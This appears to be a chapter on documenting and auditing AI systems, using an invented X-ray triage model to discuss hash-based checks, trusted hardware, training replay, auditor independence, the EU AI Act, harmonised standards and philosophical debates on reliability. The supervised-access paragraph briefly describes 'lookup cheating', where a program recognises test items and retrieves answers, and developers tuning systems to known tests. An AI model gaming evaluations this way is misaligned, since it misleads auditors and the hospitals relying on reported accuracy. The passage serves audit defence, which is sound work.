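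Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools but not to publish bad results.

### Checks that keep data and weights private

New York's auditors often struggled to get the data they needed. The X-ray company's auditor would face a similar difficulty, because the licence forbids publishing the images and the company doesn't want competitors to copy its weights. Several technical methods let outsiders check a claim about secret files without receiving copies, but each establishes less than its name may suggest.

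| Check | How it works | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited hash | The company gives an outsider the hash of a file before the test | The file has not changed since that date | Whether the contents were any good | Under an hour of computing for all the X-rays |
| Signed model | The company uses a secret key to attach a code to the weights | The weights came from the holder of the key, unaltered | Whether the model works as described | Almost nothing, but the company must guard the key |
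| Supervised access | Auditors work at the company or on monitored computers | Whatever they can test there | Anything the company keeps from them | Staff time on both sides |
| Trusted hardware | A chip runs an agreed program in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it ran | That program produced that result from those files | Whether the files and the program were suitable | Special chips and setup |
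| Replay of training | An auditor reruns randomly chosen parts of the training | The recorded data and settings produced the recorded weights in those parts | All other parts, and the quality of the data | About $20,000 for a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company proves that a calculation on secret files gave a stated result | The calculation was correct | Whether the files were sound | Usually many times the computing of the original calculation |

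A deposited hash mainly prevents later changes. If the company deposits the hash of its test set before testing, it can't drop the twenty hardest images afterwards without someone noticing. It could still deposit hashes of five different test sets and reveal only the one with the best result, so the outsider should keep a list of every deposit. Anyone who suspects that a short file contains only "180" can check by hashing that number and comparing the two hashes, so the company should add a long random string to short files before hashing them.

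A hash tree lets the company prove that one image was in the dataset without revealing the others. The company hashes each image, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash is left, which it deposits. It can later show that a particular X-ray was among the 100,000 by revealing that image and 17 hashes. An auditor could pick 50 images at random, have the company prove that each was in the dataset, and have her own radiologist check the labels. If all 50 labels are correct, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the full set are wrong. The hashes only prevent the company from substituting better images, so the result depends mainly on the radiologist's judgment.

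A signature lets a hospital's software reject model weights that someone altered on the way from the company. It gives no information about the model's quality, because a company can validly sign a model whose test was faulty.

Supervised access requires less new technology. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", closed environments where a small team can study confidential information. AI auditors could work in a similar environment, or on computers that the developer monitors. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to see the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare the next version of its system for those tests. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn of "lookup cheating", in which a program recognises a test item by its identifier and retrieves the answer. The X-ray auditor can guard against this by renaming the files and adding images that the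 company has never had.

Trusted hardware can protect both the company's weights and the auditor's images. The company puts its encrypted weights into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The auditor adds her encrypted images, and only the scores come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in public use. The auditor also has to trust the chip and its maker. For assurance level 4, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

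An auditor can replay deterministic training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the weights. The developer must deposit the hashes of all its checkpoints before the auditor chooses which parts to replay, because it could otherwise prepare convincing files for those parts alone. The last checkpoint must also match the released model, or the developer could have continued training in secret.

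Suppose the developer of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4 divides its training into 1,000 segments, and has secretly added test questions to the training data in 100 of them. If the auditor replays 29 random segments, the chance that she misses all the altered ones is about

0.9^29, or about 5%.

At $20,000 a segment, this would cost about $600,000. If the developer had altered only ten segments, the auditor would need to replay about 260 for the same chance of success, at a cost of around $5 million. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread cheating, but it becomes expensive when only a few segments have been altered. The X-ray company's auditor doesn't need to sample, because she can rerun the entire training in a day.

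With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would not have to show the auditor any images or weights. The company first deposits hashes of both. Software then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, and the company proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing the numbers. The auditor can usually check the proof quickly, but creating it is slow. If it took a thousand times as long as the original calculation, proving a five-minute test of the X-ray model would take about three and a half days, which is acceptable. Proving a day of training would take almost three years on the same equipment.

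The company could even prove that no patient code appears in both the training data and the test set. The proof would still be valid if some patients had different codes at two hospitals and so appeared in both sets. Only someone with access to the hospitals' own records could find these patients, so people still have to check whether the data are sound even when cryptography can establish that a calculation was correct.

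### Who pays, who may publish and what happens in a dispute

An auditor with complete access may still withhold criticism if the company she is auditing pays her. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may fear that a bad report will lose her the next contract. Accounting rules limit this pressure by treating a client as a possible threat to independence if it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm with $2 million in fees would reach the 15% limit with a single $300,000 contract. AI auditors may find it difficult to stay within even that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

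A better solution is for someone else to pay. Brundage and colleagues would require this at level 3, and they want research on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Hospitals considering the X-ray model could share the cost of an audit and choose the auditor themselves. They would want to know about any problems before they buy, so an auditor who hoped for more work from them would have a reason to be thorough.

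Owning shares in a developer or having worked for one can also influence auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms. Many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so the proposal would allow some to do narrow technical tasks if they disclose the connection.

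Before anyone knows the results, the contract should settle who may publish them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, should receive the full report while the public gets a version without confidential details. Developers sometimes don't disclose who tested their systems. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and the AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. If auditors have no right to publish, their clients can keep the results to themselves, as some did in New York.

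Suppose the X-ray auditor reports that the model catches 84% of urgent cases, but the company insists the figure is 90% because it thinks she was wrong to leave out patients with earlier X-rays. Brundage and colleagues recommend a procedure in which the company sees a draft and may correct factual errors or supply more evidence, but may not rewrite the conclusion. The company's objections go into the final record with the auditor's reply, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining dispute while the rest of the audit continues.

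An oversight body could also inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it poorly. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

A refusal to cooperate is harder to settle by arbitration. If the company won't show the auditor its patient lists and gives no good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have her draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do. She should then tell the hospitals that she could not confirm the 90% figure because the company prevented her from checking it.

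## Meeting documentation requirements in assessment, law and certification

If the X-ray company refuses to show its patient lists, an auditor working for hospitals can report the refusal, but an assessor with legal powers can keep the model off the market. The European Union (EU) started with a voluntary questionnaire and now gives assessors such powers over some AI products.

### From questions to verdicts

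The EU expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (July 2020) turns the seven requirements from the group's 2019 guidelines into questions that developers answer about their own systems. The transparency questions cover whether developers can trace a decision back to the data and model behind it, and whether they log decisions adequately. Those on technical robustness cover how developers test and document reliability and reproducibility.

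The list therefore covers records and repeatable tests, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. An engineer can also answer most of the questions with a quick yes, a weakness Raji and colleagues found in many checklists. Nobody checks the answers, and no answer causes a product to fail.

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set out a procedure that does end in a verdict. This is the assessment catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, first published in German in 2021 and meant for both developers and outside assessors. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The transparency dimension covers traceability, reproducibility and explainability. One of its four risk areas is auditability. The steps below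 are the catalogue's, with invented entries for the X-ray model:

| Step | Entry for auditability |
|---|---|
| Protection requirements | High, because a patient may come to harm and nobody could find out why |
| Risk analysis and objectives | The company might be unable to explain a missed case. An assessor should be able to trace any score from the past year to its model version and training images |
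| Criteria | The assessor picks 50 logged scores at random, finds the right version for all of them and gets the same scores again, to within 0.01 |
| Measures for the data | A provenance record, and a hash for each image |
| Measures for the AI component | Archived weights and a training record for every version |
| Measures for the surrounding software | The queue software logs its cut-off and the order of the queue |
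| Measures for operation | Staff delete no version while a patient can still bring a claim |
| Overall assessment | The X-ray model passes on all 50 scores. The letter summaries fail, because the supplier has withdrawn the language model that wrote them |

The assessor then sums up the whole dimension and compares it with the others. Keeping every referral letter would make the summaries easier to audit, for example, but would weaken data protection.

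The company has to set its criteria before it can show that its measures meet them. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that suitable criteria depend heavily on the application. It would be odd to hold software that inspects car bodies to the same standard as software that screens job applicants. But a company could set an easy target. If this company had required the assessor to trace only 40 of the 50 scores, a much worse archive would have passed. A hospital therefore needs to see the criteria as well as the verdict. In this example the assessor repeats the company's results, but another company could use the catalogue without an outside assessor.

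### What the AI Act requires of the X-ray company

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, makes many of these records compulsory. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans a few practices and places few or no requirements on most systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery, have the most duties. A provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name.

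The X-ray model would almost certainly be high-risk under the Act. Software that picks out images for urgent reading normally counts as a medical device in the EU, and most such software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have authorised to assess products. An AI system that is itself a medical device needing this approval is high-risk.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component of a product. The company probably couldn't use this exclusion by arguing that its model only makes a queue more efficient. The model is a product in its own right, and even a component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health.

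The company would have these main documentation duties from August 2028:

| Duty | What the company has to do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Complete a file before the first sale and keep it up to date | Records, including test reports |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Build software that records events automatically, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months | Records |
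| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Tell hospitals the model's purpose, accuracy and limits, and how to oversee it | Records and test results |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Tests |
| Retention (Article 18) | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Records |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on how the model does in use | Records and continued measurement |

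Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for a medical product. By mid-November, the hospital could lawfully delete the log entry for the man whose collapsed lung went unflagged on 14 May, perhaps before he had spoken to a lawyer. The technical file would be kept for years, but it couldn't show which version had scored his image.

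These duties mostly require the company to keep records and do enough testing to fill them in. None of them requires the company to let an independent team reproduce its results.

### Fitting existing records into Annex IV

Under *Article 11*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, the company must write one file that satisfies both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. *Annex IV*, in the same edition, lists the minimum contents in nine parts. The company already has material for most of them:

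| Part of Annex IV | Existing record | What the company still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Model card | How the model connects to the queue software, and what the radiologist sees on screen |
| 2. Development, data and tests | Datasheet, training record and test report | Reasons for trade-offs, security measures, an assessment of human oversight, and signatures on the test reports |
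| 3. Functioning and control | Results by hospital and age group | Foreseeable side effects, such as longer waits for patients the model ranks low |
| 4. Choice of measures | Test plan | Why the share of urgent cases caught is the right measure for a queue |
| 5. Risk management | The internal auditors' list of possible failures | A description of the whole system for managing risks |
| 6. Changes | Version history | Nothing, if the history is current |
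| 7. Standards | None | Harmonised standards applied, or a description of other solutions |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | None | A copy of the company's formal statement that the product meets the law |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Logs and the monthly alarm | A written monitoring plan |

Most of the missing entries concern reasons and responsibilities. An engineer can quickly copy the number of training images from the datasheet, but the company has to find whoever decided to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

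A complete file could still hide the data leakage. Annex IV requires a general description of the training data and the main characteristics of the test data. The company could truthfully write that it had 100,000 images for training and another 2,000 for testing. It must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and a manager could in good faith sign the report of 180 cases out of 200. The signature shows who is responsible, which may encourage care, but someone still has to compare the patient codes to find the leakage.

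An outside team couldn't retrain the model from the minimum file either. Annex IV covers the training methods and computing resources but doesn't mention random seeds, checkpoints or a hash for each image. The company still needs those for its own investigations.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for this kind of file, one each for data, models and applications. The X-ray company could fill in the first from its datasheet, the second from its training record and test report, and the third from its records of how hospitals use the product. Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after feedback from users and tried them on a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people in photographs and a safety system for construction sites.

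User feedback is a good way to find confusing questions, but it can't establish whether an assessor would accept the answers. A better test would be to submit completed templates to several notified bodies and count how often they asked for more information.

The European Union extended simplified documentation from small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger firms, and notified bodies must accept the form that the Commission designs for these companies. A simpler form could make files more readable, but it carries a risk if it removes detail about the data, because a small company can mix up its training and test patients as easily as a large one.

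### Who checks the product

Many high-risk systems will reach the market without any outside assessment. For most uses outside product law, such as sorting job applications, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, following a procedure in the Act, and then signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside product law, only certain biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body.

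Self-assessment invites the problem that weakened New York City's hiring law, under which employers could quietly decide that their tools were exempt. The AI Act handles this better because a provider that considers a system on the high-risk list to be harmless must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, and authorities can demand the reasoning. A provider that illegally fails to register would still be hard to find, but there would be a record of every exemption that providers do register.

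The X-ray company can't assess itself, so a notified body examines its technical file and quality management system. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs it. It can demand more evidence, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run tests of its own. As a last resort, it can access the model's weights.

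This is the closest the Act comes to reproduction by outsiders. A notified body that ran its own test on new patients would probably find that the model caught about 84% of urgent cases instead of 90%, but one that read the file and accepted the signed report would miss the difference. The law allows both approaches, so finding such a gap depends heavily on the assessors' time and skill. The company also pays for the assessment, which raises the same worry about independence as a commissioned audit, although public authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their status.

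Qualified assessors may be in short supply at first. Bodies that already assess medical devices may assess high-risk AI in those devices, provided authorities have checked that the bodies have the necessary competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how it develops or uses AI. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation has these and follows them, so a certificate on a company's website may not mean that its product was assessed.

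For the X-ray company, the certifier might confirm that a senior engineer must approve every split between training and test images, and inspect a few approvals. But the certificate would still be valid if the engineer had approved a split by image rather than by patient. A hospital can reasonably take the certificate as a sign that the company is organised, but not as evidence of how many collapsed lungs the model catches.

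The certificate doesn't show that the company meets the AI Act's rules on quality management either. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification business, compared Article 17 of the Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In its table, neither standard covers the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for managing data, but an organisation can select which controls apply. BSI earns money from new standards, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but these gaps are plausible because the older standards were not written for the Act.

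EN 18286, a new European standard, is meant to fill these gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governing, documenting and controlling the life cycle, aimed at Article 17. CEN and CENELEC are the two private organisations that write most European standards.

### Late standards and later deadlines

Authorities now presume that a provider following EN 18286 meets the requirements the standard covers, a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the decision citing it. The law firm CMS stresses that the presumption is not automatic approval. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

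It is the first harmonised standard for the Act. The others, including those on risk management, logging and cybersecurity, are unfinished as of early December 2026. So the only standard with this legal effect concerns how a company works. The X-ray company still has no harmonised standard for how to separate its patients or how many urgent cases a test set needs.

The delay led the EU to postpone the duties. The deadline for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU mainly cited the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

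Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates because it went through several steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the text on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

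The amendment also clarified that if the X-ray company lawfully sells one copy of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Medical device law applies to the model throughout.

This is convenient for companies, and it would be unreasonable to make them redo the paperwork for every old scanner at once. But the arrangement also gives them a reason not to change their models. A company that knew its model did badly on one make of scanner might hesitate to redesign the model, since a significant change would make it subject to the full set of duties.

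### Who writes the standards

AI standards involve judgements beyond engineering, such as how large a gap between hospitals A and C is acceptable. Patients have as much interest in that decision as manufacturers do. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that 17 partner and liaison organisations can comment on the drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. Commenting gives these organisations some influence, but less than a vote would.

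Outsiders find it hard to follow how the EU sets AI standards. Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission's lack of transparency*, the group complained that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works for them or what they discuss with Commission officials.

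Asked earlier about the process, the European Commission (2025) replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it is not responsible for what they produce or how. It can only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. This describes the legal arrangement fairly but answers the complaint poorly, because the Commission requested these standards to protect health and fundamental rights, and companies will gain a legal advantage by following them.

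On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The German standards organisation sold the 55-page draft of EN 18286 from €143.40 (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). Such prices might be a burden for a patients' group that wanted to comment on ten standards, though not for a manufacturer.

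### Documentation for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model that summarises the X-ray company's referral letters. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The developer must write technical documentation and provide it to authorities on request. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and give information to companies that build products on the model. Developers of open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from some of these requirements.

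*Annex XII* lists what those companies should get, including the model's architecture, number of parameters (weights), input and output formats, and the type and provenance of its training data. This information would help the X-ray company with its own Annex IV file. It wouldn't show how well the model summarises referral letters, so the company still has to test that itself. The company must also have a written agreement with its supplier on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. It would be sensible for that agreement to require notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version.

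The public summary of training content is much less detailed than a datasheet and doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the dataset. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and list the most heavily used web domains, normally the top 10% by the amount of content taken from them. A novelist could use the summary to learn that a developer had collected text from a particular site, though a small site might not be listed. She couldn't use it to confirm that her own book was in the data.

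The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties and includes a standard documentation form. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models, goes further than any requirement the X-ray company faces. It calls for independent external evaluators in many cases and for reproducible safety evaluations. Successful reproduction by third parties counts as one form of evidence. The reproducibility provisions cover only the evaluations, so developers don't have to let anyone repeat the training.

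The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to assign four roles within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe this arrangement in their safety framework. Clear roles might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI documenting the Medicare breach and warning the Australian agency, because one person would have been responsible for sending the warning.

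The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that following the Code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. Developers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

### What the public gets to see

Most of the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems go to authorities and notified bodies. A patient can't ask for the Annex IV file on the model that ranked her X-ray. She can see the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements, but the mark doesn't come with the supporting evidence.

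Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 radiology products that already carried the CE mark under medical device law. They found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had a study that went beyond accuracy and technical performance to examine, for example, whether the software changed a diagnosis or a patient's outcome. About half of the studies had neither funding nor a co-author from the vendor.

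Published evidence has become more common since then. In a follow-up with 173 products, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found at least one peer-reviewed study for 66%, up from 36%. The share with evidence beyond accuracy and technical performance rose from 18% to 31%. A third of the products still had no peer-reviewed study, and this criterion is easy to meet, since a single paper that tested the X-ray model on its leaky test set would count.

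*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products for transparency, including what it disclosed about training data, ethical considerations and limits on use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The sample is small, and the manufacturers may have given much more information to their notified bodies and customers, but a hospital comparing products before contacting vendors would learn very little from the public documentation.

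Buyers have to trust the notified body's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it, although the missing documents don't prove that these products work badly. The AI Act won't improve buyers' access to that evidence much, because a fuller Annex IV file will be just as confidential. The EU could improve it considerably by requiring manufacturers to publish test results by hospital and patient group, since these contain few trade secrets.

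Some American states have put more emphasis on public disclosure. California has two such laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers the sources of the datasets, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected the data. The law would apply to a public language model but not to the X-ray model, which only produces a score.

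The second law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Both laws require records that anyone can read, which is more than the EU requires for most high-risk products. Neither requires a developer to supply what an outsider would need to repeat a test, and no official assesses the product before it goes on sale.

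### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's price. If the X-ray company paid the highest total, €14,500, and sold its model to 40 hospitals, it would pay about €360 per hospital.

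These figures leave out the largest expense for a new company. In a study for the Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, concluded that a small business with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, roughly the study's highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance.

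CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have such a system and would only need to extend it. They are right about the X-ray company, because makers of medical devices already need one. The European Union has confirmed that these providers can include the AI Act's quality requirements in their existing systems. The think tank's figure is more realistic for a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications and has never made a regulated product.

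These are all forecasts from 2021, before legislators had settled the final text, and nobody can measure the actual costs until companies start to comply. In 2026 the European Union acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, and blamed the late standards and assessment arrangements. Uncertainty about what assessors will require also adds to costs. A company that doesn't know how many urgent cases an assessor will want may pay radiologists to label 1,000 when 300 would have been enough, or label 200 and have to start again.

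A careful company would write much of this documentation without being required to, although opponents of the rules often count all of it as a cost of regulation. The X-ray company needed its datasheet to find the leakage and its training record to investigate the missed case. The rules mainly add the declaration, the formal plans, the assessor's fees and the work of arranging existing facts in the order of Annex IV. A company that kept no records would have much more work to do, since it would have to reconstruct decisions that its staff may no longer remember.

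## Whether a system can be trustworthy without these records

The X-ray company's records take a lot of staff time, and hardly any patient will ever see them. Guidelines and laws treat them as requirements for trustworthy AI, which could mean three different things:

| Claim | Applied to documentation | Applied to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Records are part of what trustworthiness is | A model without documents is untrustworthy, however well it works | So is a model whose results no outside team could obtain again |
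| Outsiders need records to know that a system is trustworthy | A hospital can't judge the model without the company's documents | A hospital can't judge it until an independent team has reproduced the results |
| Making records improves systems | Writing a datasheet leads the company to find and fix faults | Preparing the code and data for a rerun does the same |

People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another. For example, the company's datasheet exposed its data leakage, which is good evidence that records improve models but doesn't show that a model without a datasheet is untrustworthy.

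### If the archive burned down

Suppose a fire destroys the company's entire archive, but the copies of the model in hospitals keep running. The model still gives every image the same score as before, and the same patients move up the queue. If the model was good enough to rely on before the fire, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be afterward. Documentation is therefore not part of what makes the model itself trustworthy.

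But a hospital also relies on the company to explain missed cases, retrain the model and warn of faults. The fire has made the company much worse at all three. Documentation is part of what makes the whole service trustworthy, and its loss will matter more with each new scanner and update.

The fire also prevents anyone from repeating the training, which matters even less to future patients. Repeatable scores matter more to them. If two borderline patients swap places in the ranking because the server was busy, the model is less dependable, whatever records are in the archive.

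A guideline can avoid the argument over whether trustworthy systems need records by including records in its definition of "trustworthy". The EU's expert group did this by making traceability a requirement, so an undocumented model fails automatically. But the definition alone gives a hospital no reason to reject the model. The hospital also needs to know whether records help it judge models or help companies make better ones.

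### The dispute over a breast-screening model

The best-known argument about what outsiders need to judge an AI system took place in *Nature* in 2020. Early that year, a team from Google reported that its AI system for breast screening outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations other than those used to train it. In October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that the study had less scientific value because the team had not released its code or fully described its methods.

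They listed the settings an outsider would need to retrain the system's three networks. Of the 16 that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. For two of the networks, the paper didn't give the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. It also left out the settings for augmentation, the random alterations to training images that help a model cope with variety.

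Google's team had explained that its code depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware to release. Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied that the team could have published the code anyway, with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. If the patients' images had to stay private, they wrote, the team could release the model's predictions and the correct labels, or let a few independent investigators check the analysis under supervision. They also pointed out that genomics researchers have shared complex programs and sensitive data for decades.

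McKinney and colleagues, who ran the original study, published a reply alongside the criticism and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. Any researcher could apply for access to the larger of their two datasets, and another group had already published results on it. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system, so they had no right to share it. Most of their code built on software that Google had already released. The rest, which they considered of "scant scientific value", mainly moved data around and coordinated Google's computers.

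They had several reasons for not releasing the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so people might misuse it if it were available without oversight. An attacker might also extract information about patients from the weights. They also argued that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

The addendum supports the critics, since the settings were evidently neither secret nor hard to supply. The defence of the unreleased code is weak, because the X-ray company's leakage came from code that "mainly moves data around", in a program that assigned images to the training and test sets. The reasons for not releasing the model are better, but they don't apply to supervised access by a few investigators and hardly apply to a file of predictions. The only objection in the reply to releasing predictions is a general caution about anything derived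 from patient data.

Both sides accepted that outsiders need some way to check the result, but they disagreed about how much of the developer's material outsiders need to do so. Nobody in the exchange tested the system on new patients, and a hospital could have learned more from such a test than from the learning rates. The missing settings mattered most to researchers who wanted to build on the method or find out why it worked.

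### Medicines that nobody could explain

Bioethicists have used the history of medicine to argue that people can be justified in relying on something they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

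On this view, a hospital should care about how often the X-ray model is right, and it may harm patients if it chooses a less accurate model just because staff can follow its reasoning. Some authors call the preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) try to answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

The argument works well against requiring explainability, but much less well against requiring records. A doctor can prescribe a drug with an unknown mechanism because researchers recorded who took it, at what dose and what happened to them. If those trial records disappeared and nobody remembered the results, doctors would no longer know whether the drug works.

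A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why accuracy alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This forecast was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the forecast to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Testing the network on similar records would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have confirmed the forecast. The hospital would have needed to know that the data described patients after treatment, and what treatment they had received.

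### Reliability as the ground of trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make the fullest philosophical case against requiring transparency. They define transparency as insight into a model's inner workings, usually from a second program that interprets the model. They argue that this only moves the problem to the second program. If that program highlights the part of an X-ray that supposedly led to a low score, the radiologist needs a reason to believe the highlighting, and the program may be as hard to inspect as the model.

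They propose computational reliabilism instead. A doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the model is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take over four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Each of them depends on a record:

| Indicator | What it could mean for the X-ray model | Record it depends on |
|---|---|---|
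| Verification and validation | Comparing the program's results with known answers, and its scores with radiologists' findings | Test report that describes the patients |
| Robustness analysis | Brightening or rotating images to see whether the scores hold | List of the changes and their effects |
| History of successes and failures | Looking at how the model has done in other hospitals | Logs with version numbers |
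| Expert knowledge | Having radiologists judge whether the results make medical sense | Who judged which images, and their reasons |

The best reply to the claim that reliability can replace documentation is that the measured reliability of a model depends on the patients, model version and cut-off used in the test. A hospital that knows only that the measured reliability is 90% can't tell whether the figure applies to its own patients. Durán and Jongsma don't deny this, since they are arguing against the demand to see inside the model. They note that the reliability of one cancer system, Watson for Oncology, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

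They also acknowledge that a reliable prediction justifies a belief but doesn't settle what to do. If a model correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first, and documents about the model's training wouldn't settle their disagreement.

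Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that a reliable model can become unreliable. They imagine a model that learns to predict severe cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. Its predictions are right until the factory closes, but five years later it may overdiagnose people from the same district, and some of them may have surgery they don't need. The mistake is hard to see because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it.

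They see the same weakness in the comparison with aspirin. A hospital can rely on a century of experience with aspirin because the substance and the way it works haven't changed. Many models, however, change as they take in new data, so a hospital can rely on a year's experience with the X-ray model only if somebody can establish that it is still the same version, which requires at least a hash and a date.

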